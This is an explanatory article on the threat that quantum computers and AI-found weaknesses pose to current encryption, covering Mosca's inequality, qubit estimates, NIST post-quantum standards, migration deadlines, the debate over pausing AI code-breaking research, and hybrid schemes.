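In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could solve both problems. To factor a number, his algorithm looks for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats. A quantum computer can hold a vast number of powers in one combined state and make them interfere, so that the wrong lengths mostly cancel out and a measurement gives a strong clue to the right length.

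Once the browser and the bank share a key, they both use it to encrypt the rest of their traffic with a symmetric cipher. A quantum computer would weaken these ciphers much less than the opening exchange, and longer keys would make up for it. But a spy who recorded the whole conversation and later broke the opening exchange could decrypt everything after it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, in a press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026).

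Digital signatures, which prove that a software update comes from its maker, are in one respect less urgent to replace. A future quantum computer cannot forge an update that a phone installed last year, so it is enough to replace signatures before quantum computers can forge them.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca put the timing problem into a short formula. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and z the number of years until the machine arrives. Some data will be exposed if

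x + y > z.

Suppose that migrating to quantum-safe encryption takes eight years and a quantum computer that can break today's encryption arrives in nine. A hospital that must keep each record secret for ten years needed to finish migrating a year ago, because a record encrypted today must stay secret until a year after the computer arrives. If the hospital starts now, nine years' worth of records will be exposed (10 + 8 − 9), including any from the past year that spies have already copied. A company that needs only one year of secrecy is just safe, since 1 + 8 = 9.

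The next table shows how many years of data would be exposed for other arrival dates, if migration takes eight years and spies copy everything.

| Years until the machine arrives | One-year secrets | Ten-year secrets | 25-year secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| 15 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The hospital should start now and try to finish in less than eight years, whether the machine is 5, 9 or 15 years away. Experts who disagree about the date also disagree about how many records are already lost, but not about what the hospital should do next. It could safely delay only if it were confident that the machine was more than 18 years away. The date matters more to the company with one-year secrets, which would have to start now if the machine comes in 9 years but could wait six years if it comes in 15.

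Spies don't copy everything, and most traffic is not worth storing for a decade. An embassy should therefore worry more than a shoe shop, even if both need to keep their secrets for the same length of time.

### How large a machine, and when

A good qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, might fail once in a thousand operations, but factoring an RSA-2048 number takes billions. Engineers therefore plan to combine hundreds of physical qubits into each logical qubit, which would fail far less often.

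*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced that estimate to under a million. Both papers made the same hardware assumptions, so the whole improvement came from better algorithms and error correction. The later figures in the table come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) and *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026).

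| Date of estimate | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | The same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
| November 2026 | Superconducting grid | 1 million | 2.66 days |
| November 2026 | Cat qubits with a more compact error-correcting code | 51,703 | 13.5 hours |

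The table's estimates of 20 million and 23,000 qubits are not directly comparable, because the lower one is for cat qubits. These are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error, which saves many spare qubits, and the October estimate assumes that this kind never occurs. On the superconducting grid, the estimated number of qubits needed has fallen about twentyfold. Estimates for machines built from single atoms also vary widely. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts RSA-2048 at about 67,000 to 102,000 qubits, despite its title. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) uses several linked machines and far more qubits.

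Elliptic-curve cryptography may be broken before RSA. Breaking a 256-bit curve on the atomic machine would take only about 19,000 to 26,000 qubits. With cat qubits, breaking the curve that protects bitcoin would take at most 30,000 qubits and an hour.

Existing machines are much smaller. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98, but they are more accurate. Physicists at Caltech trapped about 6,100 atoms in 2025 but did not run a program on them. In 2025 IBM planned to have a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029 and, from 2033, one with 2,000 that could run a billion operations. The design in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* needs 2,358 logical qubits and just under a billion operations of one demanding kind.

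IBM's 2033 machine would therefore be close to the required size, and z would be about seven years if the company builds it on time. Companies publish roadmaps partly to promote themselves, so a planner should expect delays. But the estimates show that z can also shrink without progress in hardware, when somebody publishes a better algorithm.

### Replacing the encryption

NIST, the American standards institute, published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. They specify methods that run on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum ones. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which relies on different mathematics,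 as a backup for ML-KEM.

Governments have set deadlines for the change. The American and Google dates below come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and the British and European dates come from official guidance published in 2025.

| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Finish by 2030, brought forward in 2026 from 2035 |
| US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases from January 1, 2027 |
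| United Kingdom | Plans by 2028, the most important systems by 2031, the rest by 2035 |
| European Union | First steps by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, as much of the rest as feasible by 2035 |
| Google | Finish by 2029 |

By Mosca's inequality, an agency that finishes replacing its encryption at the end of 2030 protects all its ten-year secrets only if no quantum computer can break the old encryption before the end of 2040. For a British organisation that finishes at the end of 2035, the date is the end of 2045. Some secrets could therefore be exposed even if these deadlines are met, so agencies need to move their long-lived secrets to the new encryption first.

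In October 2025, the network company Cloudflare measured that more than half of the web traffic it received from people already used post-quantum key agreement. Most of those people had only let their browsers update. Signatures are much further behind. A browser trusts a website's certificate because a chain of signatures links it to a root certificate the browser already holds. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the system is secure only once no vulnerable root remains. A single old root that a browser still accepts could let a forger impersonate even a bank that has upgraded everything.

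Many organisations also don't know where they use encryption, because it is built into software, door locks and payment terminals they bought from others. Some equipment can't receive updates. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that intelligence agencies and military commands may have to keep equipment running for decades. Small hospitals and water companies may lack the staff to inventory their encryption, let alone replace it.

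Moving faster also carries risks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A failed update can take down a payment system as thoroughly as an attack. Most organisations should probably upgrade the encryption for web connections and long-lived secrets immediately, and change the rest in the order that testing allows.

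### Why prevention plays a small part

Banning quantum computers would give up their benefits, which may include better simulations of medicines and materials, to avoid a harm that new encryption can mostly prevent. A ban would also work only if every capable country complied, and each would have reason to suspect that the others' intelligence agencies were continuing in secret.

In September 2024 the United States began requiring licences to export to many countries quantum computers with at least 34 qubits and a low enough error rate, along with some components and cooling equipment. Several allies have similar rules. These controls can delay a country that cannot make the parts itself. In Mosca's inequality, a two-year delay protects as much data as finishing the migration two years sooner, but only from the country that the controls delay.

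Export controls cannot stop a country from building its own quantum computer. In 2025 Chinese physicists described a 105-qubit chip, which has as many qubits as Google's. There is also no obvious chokepoint, because superconducting machines need extremely cold refrigerators while atomic ones need lasers. Anyone can read the algorithms, and restricting hardware will not recover data that spies have already copied.

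Quantum sensing and communication require different measures. Quantum sensors, which measure gravity, magnetic fields or time, could guide ships when satellite navigation fails and might eventually help find submarines. Their military effects would probably grow gradually, giving armed forces time to test the sensors and adapt, and export controls may preserve a lead for a while. Quantum communication can reveal whether someone has eavesdropped on the exchange of a key, but it needs special equipment and a separate way to confirm who is at the other end. China has built a quantum communication network thousands of kilometres long. For most users, post-quantum encryption is cheaper because it runs on the computers and cables they already have.

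### Replacements can fail too

Nobody has proved that the new methods are secure. Cryptographers trust a method because many skilled people have tried to break it and failed, and that trust is sometimes misplaced. In July 2022 NIST kept a method called SIKE in its competition for further study. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The approach behind SIKE was eleven years old, and the attack relied on a theorem from 1997. An organisation that had switched entirely to SIKE would have been less safe than one that had kept its existing encryption.

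Lattices have survived more study, but on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published findings about them that it had made with AI, including a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the family to which ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong. Otto reports that Anthropic considers the method no practical threat but has become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions". She adds that the research did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice methods. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

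Valsorda finds the episode reassuring because it shows that the AI companies are attacking the new standards and that this was the best they had found. That is fair evidence about current models, but weaker evidence about the models of 2028.

### What AI found in the old encryption

The more urgent discovery was of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are still moving up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

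They did not say which methods are weak. An NSA advisory told operators to look for several methods, including 256-bit elliptic curves, but still allowed larger curves and RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred the same larger curves and RSA keys. Schneier later heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, was broken.

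Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack is faster than the method is supposed to allow, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack by an ordinary computer on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹¹⁰ steps would be about 260,000 times faster, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need 41 million years. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same computer would finish in two weeks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the real attack is closer to 2⁸⁰ steps than to 2¹¹⁰.

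Hurst adds that outsiders can decide what to do without settling this question. Organisations should move to the new standards quickly if the curves are weak, and even if the curves are sound, a quantum computer will eventually break them. The AI findings mainly strengthen the case for hurrying, and they mean the work of switching would not be wasted even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer.

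### Whether to pause the research

The NSA responded to the findings by asking the companies to pause, according to several news reports. According to a Reuters account in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, Anthropic as early as October. The NSA is also reportedly considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at important results. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement announced no pause. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the NSA disputed the reports on December 8.

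The case for a pause is that a working attack would be extremely valuable to thieves. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' research. Schneier expects OpenAI's restrictions to help for a few months, until open models catch up. Those months would cover part of the companies' own migration, but not the migration of an agency with a 2030 deadline.

Goldwasser wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose, and when, without slowing the research. Cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The events of 2026 support this argument, since governments and companies sped up their migration only because people had looked for weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have largely followed the advice on disclosure by reporting the flaws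 to the government and withholding their methods. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping customers develop new attacks.

A pause would do the most damage to research on the replacements. If ML-KEM has a serious flaw, it is much better to learn of it now than after every bank has installed it. Another flaw in the old elliptic curves would change fewer plans, because organisations already have to replace them. A narrow pause on turning known weaknesses into working attacks would therefore be easier to defend than a general one. The proposed first look has a different problem, because an agency that breaks foreign codes can benefit from a flaw for as long as others don't know about it. Outsiders would need some assurance that the agency would pass on what it learned.

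### Insuring against both failures

A hybrid scheme protects data even if one of its two methods fails. Two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine the secrets into a single key. A spy has to break both methods to recover the key. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE combined with an elliptic curve on real web traffic. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the curve still protected that traffic from anyone with an ordinary computer.

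Suppose that ordinary computers have a 10% chance of breaking the curve within the next ten years and a 10% chance of breaking ML-KEM. If these risks are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1%. If each 10% includes a shared 5% chance that better AI breaks both, that figure rises to slightly more than 5%. The hybrid is still safer than either method alone, but by much less than if the risks were independent.

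A hybrid's security also depends on its parts. The most widely available hybrid uses a 256-bit curve, the kind that may have been weakened, and the curve adds no protection against a large quantum computer. Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts this hybrid, contrary to all its previous recommendations. He still advises moving to it quickly because ML-KEM should protect the traffic. For secrets that must last for decades, it may be worth combining ML-KEM with HQC, since neither relies on the curve.

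ML-KEM adds only about 2,300 bytes to the opening messages of each web connection, less than a small image. Post-quantum signatures add more, because the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a connection usually carries several. Running the old and new methods together also adds code in which programmers can make mistakes, and requires another migration when the old method is no longer worth keeping.

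The other form of insurance is crypto-agility, which means building systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm without replacing the system. It shortens the next migration (y). If the hospital could switch in one year instead of eight, and the machine was still nine years away, two years' worth of ten-year records would be exposed instead of nine. Agility does not protect data that spies have already copied, so owners still need hybrids. Together they are a robust strategy because they give acceptable protection whether the old method or the new one fails first.

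Agility requires an inventory, regular tests and staff who can carry out the change. It can also create a weakness if a system keeps accepting old algorithms, because an attacker may trick the system into using one. Owners therefore have to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones. It costs least to ask for all this before buying. An electricity meter installed in 2027 may still be in use in 2045, and if its encryption fails and it cannot take an update, the utility will have to send somebody to replace it.
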